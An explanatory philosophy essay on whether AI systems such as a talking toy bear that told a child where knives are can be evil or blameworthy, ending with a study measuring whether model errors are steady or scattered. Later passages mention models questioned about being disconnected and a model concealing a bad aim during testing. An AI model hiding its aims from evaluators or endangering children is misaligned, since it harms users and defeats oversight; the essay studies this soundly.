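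They do not concede it for autonomous machines, which they argue are less like tools than like children. Parents may deserve part of the blame for what a child does, but normally the blame doesn't pass back to them. They add that some programs make decisions at random, and that someone who gives a friend a coin is hardly responsible for what the friend decides by tossing it. Other programs learn from experience and come to behave in ways their programmers can't explain. They conclude that harm from programs like these is evil for which neither people nor nature is directly responsible.

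GPT-4o fits both descriptions. But the coin example leaves out the person who decided to toss the coin. If a babysitter flips a coin to decide whether to tell a toddler where the knives are, and the result is that she tells, she is to blame. She couldn't predict the result, but she knew that one of the outcomes was dangerous.

### Accountable but not responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argued that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They called this "mind-less morality". Their argument depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. For example, a mechanic and an insurer look at different features of the same car, and neither is wrong.

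At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

They illustrate this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British computer scientist Donald Michie made out of about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside it stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss the operator removes the beads drawn in that game, and after a win adds more beads of the colours drawn, so the machine eventually stops losing. Someone who watches one game sees no adaptation, but over a tournament the play visibly improves, and at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who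 can see inside the boxes finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace isn't an agent.

Whether Kumma is an agent also depends on the observer. A child hears a bear that responds, gives different answers to the same question, and picks up on earlier remarks, which arguably meets all three criteria. An engineer knows that the model produces nothing until someone speaks and that its numbers stay the same throughout the conversation, and could reasonably say that the bear fails the second and third.

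Floridi and Sanders propose using a threshold to tell good agents from evil ones. People choose something observable about the agent's behaviour, ideally something they can measure, and decide how much of it to tolerate. The agent is good if all its actions stay within that limit and evil otherwise. For a spam filter, the measure might be the share of messages it sorts wrongly. For Kumma, it might be the share of conversations in which a child who asks about knives learns where they are. Even if the measurement is exact, somebody has to choose the limit, and a parent might choose a very different one from a sales manager.

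In their vocabulary, a machine that causes evil is accountable for it but not responsible. "Accountable" means only that the machine is the source of the harm, which is a much weaker claim than the one at issue in the debate about psychopaths. When a search dog finds a lost child, it is the source of something good, even though the dog is only playing a game. Oedipus is the source of something terrible, although he tried hard to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother.

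If a machine is accountable, the right response is to correct it, disconnect it or delete it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, to which Floridi contributed, describes this as a move from punishment and reward to "accountability and censure". FoloToy did something similar in November 2025, when it took the bear off sale and reviewed its safety without having to decide whether the bear deserved it.

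### Objections to the category

Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, objects that to call any agent accountable for the good or evil it causes is "simply to dilute the concept of morality". Such broad usage also weakens the word "evil". The 2001 paper's shorter definition, "any patient-unfriendly message", drops the requirement of severity, so even a rude email would be evil. A spam filter that blocks a genuine message has also served as an example of artificial evil. Card, who reserved the word for intolerable harms, would hardly accept that.

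Floridi and Sanders say that their definition is minimal on purpose. They reject a stricter one, which requires the evildoer to act consciously and wilfully, because it covers only moral evil. It would exclude earthquakes, which theologians have long called evil without attributing intent to them. Their reason is fair, but it means that artificial evil is evil only in the broad sense. Someone who calls Kumma's answer an artificial evil therefore isn't contradicting someone who says it was not evil in the narrow sense.

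A more practical worry is that the category hides the people who made the machine. If a company can call a harm artificial, it may sound as though nobody did it. Floridi and Sanders can reply that finding the source of a harm is separate from finding someone to blame, so naming the machine as the source doesn't clear anyone else of blame. They keep these tasks apart in their 2004 paper. In their 2001 paper, however, they go further and say that digital agents are becoming autonomous enough to "pre-empt the possibility" that their creators are morally accountable for the agents' misbehaviour, though nothing in the definition of artificial evil supports that claim.

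*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Designers have more control than parents, who can't choose how a child's brain works or test it on thousands of questions before the child is born. This weakens the comparison with parents and children, which suggests that a designer's responsibility could end. Parents also stop taking the blame partly because their child has become an adult who can take it.

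Floridi and Sanders also compare artificial agents to pets, which can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. That comparison seems closer, and it counts against excusing the makers, because people blame the owner of a dog that bites, at least if he knew it was dangerous and let it loose.

Brey (2014), a philosopher of technology, proposes an alternative, which he calls structural ethics and artifact ethics, that gives artefacts a role in morality without making them moral agents. An engineer could still trace the knife answer to a missing instruction or a weak filter without calling the bear any special kind of agent.

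Another objection concerns the larger theory behind the category. According to Floridi's information ethics, everything that exists is an information object that has some value in itself and deserves some respect. To apply this to computers, Floridi and Sanders rank the possible states of a system from better to worse, and call a change for the worse an increase in "entropy", a word borrowed from physics. On this basis they argue that a program can be a victim of evil as well as a source of it.

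In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, Brey (2008) rejects this account of value. He argues that people may owe respect to a rock or a cultural treasure even if it has no value in itself, and that they need good reasons before valuing all information objects for their own sake. Capurro thinks things have value only in relation to those who value them. He adds that Floridi's rules against entropy seem to forbid deleting spam and viruses.

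Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, replies that this value is minimal and easily overridden, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who denies it. He points out that many people in the past saw no intrinsic value in slaves or foreigners, and that it would be odd to say they were right until someone proved them wrong. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he adds that people accept counterintuitive truths elsewhere, such as that whales are not fish, and should be willing to do so in ethics. But slaves and foreigners have lives that can go badly for them, and it isn't obvious that a database does.

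The possible victim in the Kumma case is a child, and a cut hand is bad for a child on any theory, so the case doesn't depend on who is right about this. Only the claim that programs can be victims depends on the wider account of value.

Floridi's defence of levels of abstraction, in the same 2008 reply, is more useful here. He insists that people should choose a level to suit their purpose, as they choose a tool to suit a job. Someone looking for the fault in a toy can reasonably examine only the toy, but someone who wants to know who deserves blame can't leave out the people who built and sold it.

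### A free will defence for makers

In *A new problem of evil?*, a three-page article in *Religious Studies*, Aslantatar (2025) revives the category of artificial evil and treats it as a mixture of moral and natural evil. It resembles moral evil because people design the machines, and natural evil because the harm can occur without anyone intending it. Aslantatar argues that artificial evil is still evil because the suffering is real, just as artificial intelligence is still a form of intelligence.

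The article also draws a parallel with the free will defence, which philosophers of religion use to answer the charge that evil is incompatible with an all-powerful and wholly good God. In the best-known version, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that God might have had a good reason to allow evil. Creatures who can freely choose between right and wrong may be worth having, and even an all-powerful being can't make them choose what is right while leaving them free. A defence only has to show that God and evil could exist together, so Plantinga doesn't claim to know that this is God's actual reason. Aslantatar asks whether autonomy in machines might be justified in a similar way, even if it results in harm.

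If the parallel holds, a toymaker could argue that bears that talk freely are worth having even though they will sometimes say something dangerous. The argument has some merit for general-purpose models. A chatbot that refused every question about knives would be little use to a cook, and developers don't yet know how to build one that can discuss anything without ever misjudging its user.

But the free will defence depends on freedom being valuable enough to outweigh the evil. One reason to value freedom is that creatures arguably can't be morally good without a choice. Kumma's autonomy is valuable mainly because children enjoy it and parents pay for it. Some of that autonomy is only the random choice of the next fragment of text, which nobody thinks benefits the bear itself.

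The defence also assumes that God could not have had the good without risking the evil. In *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, Cohen (2025) tries to get round Plantinga's argument by assuming that "morally innocent freedom" is valuable. If this means freedom to choose among harmless options, God could have created plenty of it without any wrongdoing. That may or may not be enough for people, but it is surely enough for a toy. A toy bear could make up any number of stories about fireflies without ever discussing where to find knives. Curio's rocket already refused most questions of that kind.

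The free-will defence usually holds free creatures responsible for the moral evil they do. Natural evil needs a further argument. Plantinga suggests that free nonhuman persons might cause it, while Mawson argues in *The possibility of a free-will defence for the problem of natural evil* that creatures with the relevant kind of freedom could not exist without suffering some natural evil. A toymaker can pass the blame to the bear only if the bear is capable of deserving it. Floridi and Sanders deny that it is, and if they are right, the defence excuses the maker and leaves no one else to blame.

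The defence is also less relevant to makers than to God. Floridi and Sanders pointed out in 2001 that artificial evil raises no puzzle like the one about God, because its creators are fallible, only partly informed and possibly malevolent. It isn't surprising that a toy company and a dangerous toy exist in the same world, so showing that they can would not help FoloToy. The company would have to show that it was right to take the risk.

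A toymaker that tested its bear for months and missed one strange phrasing has at least a partial excuse because, unlike an all-knowing God, it can plead ignorance. But a company that knows it makes mistakes has a reason to look for them before a child finds them, and the plain question about knives would have been easy to test.

Profit weakens the parallel further. God, as most believers think of him, doesn't need anything from his creatures, whereas FoloToy made money from the toy while the children who played with it bore the risk. Bicycle makers also make money from a product that sometimes hurts children, so profit alone doesn't make this wrong. But profit gives a company a motive to exaggerate the benefits of a talkative toy and play down the danger, so parents have reason to distrust the company's judgement that the risk was worth taking. A bicycle maker can defend its product with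 brake tests and accident figures. To defend Kumma in the same way, FoloToy would need to show how often the bear gave dangerous answers and what the company had done to prevent them.

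## Can a machine deserve blame?

Philosophers who think a machine such as Kumma can't deserve blame disagree about what it lacks. Some say it lacks feelings, while others say it lacks a life of its own or any understanding of what its words mean.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible. It must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement; it must have, or be reasonably able to get, the information it needs to assess its choice; and it must control which option it takes. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, set much the same conditions and think engineers could build all of them into a machine to some extent, giving it a weaker form of moral agency. They also distinguish applying a moral standard from working out what it should be. A machine could apply a standard its designers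 had chosen without being a full moral agent.

Kumma may fail the information condition if FoloToy never told the model that it was talking to children. Most of the dispute is about whether a machine can make moral judgements at all.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that systems built like today's chatbots can't be morally responsible for anything. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

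1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
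5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and the thought means something to them. If there is no dog, they are mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, the temperature of the room, but only because people designed the scale and know how to read it. If it shows the wrong number, it is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the person's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

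If a chatbot is like the thermometer, Kumma's sentence about the kitchen drawer means something only to the people who hear it. The bear would then be neither evil nor stupid, at least if being stupid means making a mistake of one's own.

Keshet explains commitment by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed to a course of action and can defend it or take it back. Likewise, someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she broke it and admit that the failure was hers. The movements of a person having a seizure express no such commitment, so people don't blame that person for them.

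Keshet argues that models can't do this because their training captures regularities in how people use language, not what the language means. He draws on two older arguments. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and argued that following rules for symbols is not understanding them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that can define them only by other symbols, like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Some newer models also process images and sound, but Keshet cites evidence that they often rely on text and neglect the image.

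Keshet argues that the randomness in sampling makes a model's answers unpredictable, which can look like choice, but does not make them the model's own. A bear that refuses the knife question 95% of the time has not changed its mind when it answers the other 5% of the time. He takes the same view of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce several explanations and pick the most common one, but he denies that it weighs them as competing reasons.

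### Does it prove too much?

Much of this could also describe a brain. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals that reach it, with some randomness. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a whole brain as a device that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, without mentioning reasons or promises. If being describable in this way ruled out responsibility, nobody would ever deserve blame.

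Keshet can answer this in part, because he allows that intrinsic intentionality may be a physical process and ties free will to acting for reasons, not to escaping causes. So he doesn't think a mechanical description alone rules out responsibility. But then the details of sampling matter little to the question of blame. A developer can set a model to always pick the most likely fragment, and by Keshet's standards this wouldn't change how much blame the bear deserves. His point about sampling is a good reply to anyone who mistakes varied output for choice, but it doesn't rule out that something else in the model amounts to choosing.

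The argument depends on the claim that a model's words mean nothing to the model, and Keshet's support for this claim is weaker. He says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage, but in the later one developers sample replies from the model and reward the better ones. A model that makes too little use of a picture still has some connection to what the picture shows, though a poor one.

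In an appendix, Keshet replies to four objections. One comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had them. Keshet answers that a useful prediction doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. This answer seems right if Keshet's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality is sound, but Dennett rejected that distinction.

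Another objection comes from functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that two systems with the same inputs and outputs may differ in whether anything means something to them. Most functionalists would agree, because they care about what happens between input and output, but they would ask which causal role the model lacks.

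The compatibilist objection is more serious. Compatibilists think people can be free even if everything they do has a cause, as long as the process behind their actions responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that models respond to reasons. Whether they do is at least partly a matter for experiment. If Kumma reliably stopped naming the drawer once the conversation indicated that the speaker was three, a compatibilist would have some evidence that it was responding to a reason. Keshet could reply that the bear had reacted to the child's age without recognising it as a reason, but he doesn't explain what a model would have to do to show such recognition.

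The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may say people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no ability to reconcile the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar failings, including values that shift with the wording of a question. It also describes the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. People contradict themselves too, but when a friend points this out, they usually feel some pressure to give up one of the claims, and they may remember the embarrassment. A chatbot can also withdraw a claim when a user points out a contradiction, but unless the product has a memory, the correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

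Keshet may well be right about Kumma. Nobody has shown that the word "drawer" means anything to GPT-4o, and people shouldn't blame something without a reason to think it can deserve blame. But this makes his conclusion provisional, while he presents it as following from how the systems work.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches the same conclusion without relying on what happens inside a model. He thinks that committing oneself to a claim means having a certain standing among people, who can challenge the claim and impose consequences if it fails. On his view, an experiment on a model could no more show that it has made a commitment than a chemical test could show that a banknote is legal tender. He applies this to research in which models sometimes detected a concept that an experimenter had planted in their internal activity. Such results may show that a model can monitor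 itself, but not that it is accountable to anybody. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this standing. If they could, people would have to decide whether doing so made sense.

### Feelings and remorse

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms cannot be moral agents for the same reason. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. It need not be the same kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But a being that has never felt "the sharpness of a knife blade" or anything else can have "values" only as items on a list. It cannot value anything, and so cannot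 act for moral reasons.

Véliz also doubts that rules could make up for the lack of feeling. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the robot would refuse to vaccinate a child. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would still be following a stand-in and would go wrong again in the next unforeseen case.

In support, Véliz also wrote that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This is less convincing now that chatbot users routinely change the answers they get by giving reasons, although Véliz could say that the model treats these as further instructions. Her claim about feeling doesn't depend on this one.

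In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that a being could learn what matters about pain without feeling it. Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. People can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. Semler also imagines a zombie that injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. It is hard to say why its lack of feeling should excuse it.

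Véliz's best answer is that the people in such examples have all felt some pain and can extend their understanding from there. Semler concedes that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible remains speculative. Semler also doesn't count simple chatbots as moral agents. Both philosophers would therefore probably excuse Kumma, but Semler would excuse the bear because of its limited reasoning, which better engineering might improve.

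In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) thinks that machines lack something else, a life in which a decision could matter to them. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health, and if they don't, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Brian has been sensible, because a sum is the same problem whoever does it. But Adam's decision is his own, and if he regrets it, his remorse will be about what he did, not what the app advised.

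Sparrow draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who held that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Some people can "stand behind" their words because of how they have lived, while the same words would be banal on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that a machine stakes nothing on its judgement and has no life that guilt could spoil or forgiveness could change. He thinks no amount of output could establish that its remorse was real. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, so he would presumably object to calling the bear either "foolish" or "evil".

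Sparrow explains persuasively why Adam can't hand his decision to an app, but he is less persuasive about remorse, which he thinks people recognise mainly in faces and bodies. Yet people often believe a letter of apology from someone they have never met. They do assume that a person with a life like theirs wrote it, which supports his view. But that assumption explains why people would doubt a machine's remorse better than it shows that a machine could never have any.

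### Companies as agents without feelings

People blame companies, even though a company has no face and feels no pain. List thinks such blame is often reasonable, and that AI systems could come to deserve blame in the same way.

List defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on the two together. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Like other functionalists, List thinks many different materials could support such states, including a person's brain, a robot's electronics, and a company's people working under rules. He describes groups of this kind as AI systems with social hardware. He thinks their beliefs and goals are real because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without them, just as physicists can't explain falling objects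 without gravity.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers who believe that groups can be agents would blame the company itself, on top of any blame its staff deserve.

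List warns that wanting someone to blame isn't enough to justify blame, since nobody should blame a hurricane merely because no person is at fault. To deserve blame, a company has to meet his three conditions. Well-organised companies can, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their decisions and get reasons. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an agent "conversable". In 2021 List thought existing AI systems fell short of this, but he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not qualify.

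Chatbots now seem able to discuss what they have done, but their explanations may have little to do with what produced their answers. If a parent asks a chatbot why it told a child about the knife block, it will probably explain and apologize, but the model generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text. Company spokesmen also make up reasons afterwards, but an investigator can at least question the people who made the decision.

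The comparison with companies is weakest on the question of feeling. A ferry company's managers, for example, know what it is to be afraid of drowning. List considers the objection that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do, and answers that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds, not how. That may be enough to make the company an agent, but it doesn't answer Véliz, who could say that the company gets its moral understanding from members who can feel, and a language model has no members. Semler acknowledges this difference too, and so doesn't rest the case for nonconscious moral agents on companies.

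### Resentment and the three kinds of responsibility

In "Freedom and Resentment", an essay from the early 1960s, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility by looking at how people respond to one another, rather than for a special property inside the agent. If one man shoves another out of contempt, the victim resents it, and if the first man is sorry, the victim may forgive him. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. He thought that to be responsible is to be someone towards whom these attitudes are appropriate.

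People withdraw resentment for two reasons. A friend who misses an appointment because of a late train has an excuse, but people could still resent that friend on another occasion. A small child or a person with a delusion is exempt from resentment, at least for the time being. People take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards them, seeing them as cases to manage or treat, and may feel fear or pity but not resentment.

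Whether the world is deterministic has little bearing on blame. People don't stop resenting an insult when they hear that every event has a cause. Wilby argues that if a mechanical description of a person doesn't cancel blame, such a description shouldn't rule out blaming a machine in advance either. The question is then whether the machine can take part in the practice of blaming others and answering for its own actions.

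People already blame machines, at least in experiments. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), participants in one experiment gave fairly similar amounts of blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. Véliz, by contrast, wrote that people feel no moral outrage against algorithms. Strawson's question, however, is whether the response is appropriate, and people's reactions don't settle that, since they also get angry at printers.

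His approach makes this hard to answer because it gives existing practice so much authority. *Who is responsible?* (2025) discusses the philosopher Kate Manne's criticism that people often use reactive attitudes to keep vulnerable groups in their place rather than to respond to real wrongs. If a whole society can resent the wrong people, it can also resent the wrong machines or fail to resent the right ones.

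Strawson also says little about those who are only partly exempt, such as an older child. The American philosopher David Shoemaker deals with them by distinguishing answerability from attributability and accountability, the two kinds of responsibility at issue in the dispute over psychopaths. Wilby explains all three as follows:

- **Attributability:** the act comes from what the agent deeply cares about.
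- **Answerability:** the act was, or could have been, the result of weighing alternatives, so it makes sense to ask why the agent did this and not something else.
- **Accountability:** the act shows how much regard the agent has for other people, which makes resentment or gratitude fitting.

This is a more demanding sense of "accountability" than Floridi and Sanders's, which only requires being the source of a harm. Answerability may be the easiest of the three for a machine to reach, but a machine can be answerable without being to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that someone who has to answer for an act may be able to justify it, showing there was no fault, or excuse it, admitting the fault but showing they aren't to blame. A chatbot that could give its true reasons for naming the drawer would be answerable. It would be accountable only if its answer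 also showed how much or how little the child mattered to it.

### Wilby's hybrid

Wilby sorts AI systems into tools, hybrid agents and fully autonomous agents. A tool can't take part in moral relations however clever it is, so people should take the objective attitude toward it and control or repair it. A fully autonomous agent would take part much as an adult does. A hybrid is in between. It might, for example, be good at working out how to achieve goals that people set.

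He applies Shoemaker's scheme to the hybrid inconsistently. He first suggests that such a machine could be answerable and accountable, but that its acts would not be attributable to it because it has no ends of its own. Later he calls a semi-automated car answerable but not accountable, because its actions don't come from a "deep self". By his own definitions, lacking a deep self is a reason to deny attributability.

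Wilby's more interesting claim is that extreme acts call for a lower standard of responsibility. Helping a very fragile person may take exceptional sympathy, and people who lack it aren't to blame if they fail. But seeing that torture is wrong takes hardly any sympathy, so even a psychopath has no excuse for it. Similarly, a hybrid that deliberates well but has only weak affective empathy is more likely to do something terrible, but has no excuse, because even weak empathy is enough to see that a terrible act is wrong. Wilby concludes that the hybrid, rather than the fully autonomous agent, is the most likely to be capable of extreme moral evil.

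Wilby only supposes that a machine has weak affective empathy. He doesn't argue that any machine does, or explain how an engineer would tell weak empathy from none. That difference determines whether the machine can be blamed. A psychopath has presumably been hurt and frightened himself, so he can draw on that experience when he considers what he is doing to his victim. A machine that feels nothing would fail even Wilby's lower standard, and on his scheme people should then treat it as a tool. Véliz would say that no existing machine feels anything. Wilby could require only cognitive empathy, as Semler does, but he would then need a reason to think that working out what a victim feels is enough for blame.

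It is also not clear that a fully autonomous machine would be safer. Wilby thinks it would be more closely integrated into everyday moral life, and he recommends building machines that can take a full part in that life, including by apologizing and forgiving. But taking part in moral life makes an agent responsible without making it good. Many of the officials who ran the Nazi deportations had friends and families, and could resent a slight or accept an apology.

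Kumma's knife answer is far less serious than torture, so it falls under the lower, ordinary standard, by which weak empathy can be an excuse. Oddly, then, even if Kumma had the weak empathy that Wilby imagines, Wilby would probably have to excuse it for this answer.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

If a mother tells Kumma that it put her daughter in danger, the bear may well apologize. It loses nothing by apologizing, and the model's weights don't change, so a bear in another house could give the same dangerous answer that evening.

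Between people, blame can begin what the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker calls moral repair. The wrongdoer feels remorse, the victim may forgive, and the two find a way to go on. Wilby thinks the most serious wrongs often block this process, because the evildoer feels no remorse and nobody can demand forgiveness from the victim. With a machine that feels nothing, the process can't begin even after a small wrong.

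Blame can also improve behaviour, but Sileno and Zurek point out that it does so only if the recipient is susceptible to it. They see the rewards and punishments that developers use to train models as a very simple counterpart of pleasure and pain. Such training works, and OpenAI could use it to make the knife answer rarer. But a developer can adjust a model without thinking that it deserved anything, just as an owner can train a puppy. Véliz writes that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since taking away freedom can't punish something that doesn't value it.

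Some of the benefits of blame don't require a guilty machine. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that the broader purpose of accountability is to promote learning, trust and better behaviour, and that blame is only one of its uses. If Kumma could accurately explain what led to its answer, an engineer would learn more from that explanation than from an apology.

Some machines could also make amends with money. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare AI agents with ships in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds or halt its software.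 Kumma has no money, and seizing the bear would mostly punish the family that bought it.

Véliz fears that blaming machines will let the people who design and sell them escape blame, and there is some evidence for this. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes another experiment, in which participants read about real AI failures. When the story included a moral violation, they attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. This is a good reason to be careful about blaming a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine is innocent, just as a clerk may be at fault even if his manager blames him to protect himself.

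Whether blame is useful and whether it is deserved are separate questions. People blame dead tyrants, who can no longer repent or pay, and a ship can be held liable for damage without deserving blame. Leibo and colleagues would set aside the question of whether blame is deserved, because they treat responsibility as a status that communities give to things when doing so helps solve a problem. But a parent deciding whether to be angry with the bear or with the company that sold it has a practical reason to ask which deserves blame.

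## Do harmful outputs come from bad aims or from mistakes?

Whether or not a machine can deserve blame, researchers can investigate why it gives a harmful answer. Some ask it the same question many times to see how consistent the wrong answers are, and others look inside the model for something like a bad character. When an AI agent has done real damage, investigators try to work out what it was trying to do.

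### Steady and scattered errors

Suppose a researcher asks Kumma 100 times where the knives are, in a new conversation each time. If the bear names the drawer every time, something in the model or its instructions reliably produces that answer. If it names the drawer 30 times and refuses the other 70, chance partly determines the answer.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this difference into a number. They wanted to know whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They used a standard formula from statistics:

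error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake on every run and 1 for a model whose answers scatter evenly around the right one.

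In the bear's case, each run scores 1 if the bear names the drawer and 0 if it doesn't, and the right score is always 0.

| Runs in 100 that name the drawer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the middle row the average score is 0.3, so the bias is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. The 30 bad runs each lie 0.7 from the average and the 70 good ones lie 0.3 from it. The average squared distance is therefore 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

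With one yes-or-no question, error-incoherence is just one minus the error rate, so it adds no information. It becomes useful with many questions, where it is the total variance divided by the total error. For example, two bears might each face ten dangerous questions. The first answers each question badly 30% of the time. The second always answers the same three badly and never the other seven. Both are wrong 30% of the time, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0.7 and the second has 0. The second bear is probably easier to fix, since FoloToy could write a filter for three known questions.

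Hägele and colleagues use a similar formula for programming tasks, counting each test that the model's code should pass as a yes-or-no question. For multiple-choice questions, their main formula compares the probabilities the model gives to the different answers. They got similar results with other versions.

### What the repeated runs showed

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. These were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times. The questions came from tests of science and general knowledge, a set of real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4's response to one question about disconnection was different on nearly every run.

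On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain the rise, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

When the researchers instead used a developer-provided setting to make the models think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. It is therefore doubtful that length itself causes the incoherence. Losing track of a problem may make a model both write more and answer unpredictably.

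The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as scattered or more so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which means the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

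In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues take this as some evidence that future AI failures will look like industrial accidents. They imagine a model that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

If a bear's errors are scattered, combining several answers to the same question can reduce them. Hägele and colleagues found that this reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. FoloToy could have the model draft eleven replies to the knife question and let the bear name the drawer only if at least six drafts did. That would cut a 30% error rate to about 8%, but it wouldn't help with a bear that always names the drawer. The method works for a toy that only talks, but an agent that deletes files or spends money can't usually try eleven times and pick the best result.

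### A steady error need not be malicious

A mistake can produce the same error every time. If FoloToy never told the model that its users were children, the bear might name the drawer in 100 runs out of 100, because that is a good answer for an adult. Its error-incoherence would be 0, the value that Hägele and colleagues associate with steady pursuit of the wrong objective, even though the cause would be a missing sentence in FoloToy's instructions.

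Training can produce consistent errors too. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. If raters rewarded every clear and useful answer and never considered small children, the model might meet its training objective perfectly and still tell every child where the knives are. The researchers expect the second part to matter more as models improve, because better models will come closer to meeting whatever objective they are trained on.

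Scattered errors don't rule out bad aims either. A card player who cheats on one hand in ten, choosing the hands at random to avoid being noticed, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9 even though he planned to be unpredictable.

Critics of the paper have pressed the same point about very capable systems. A model that almost never fails could have tiny variance and even smaller bias, which would give it an error-incoherence close to 1. That figure wouldn't show what the model would do when it did fail. A model that concealed a bad aim during testing would make no relevant errors to measure. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They can measure bias only where the right answer is known, and it rarely is for hidden goals.

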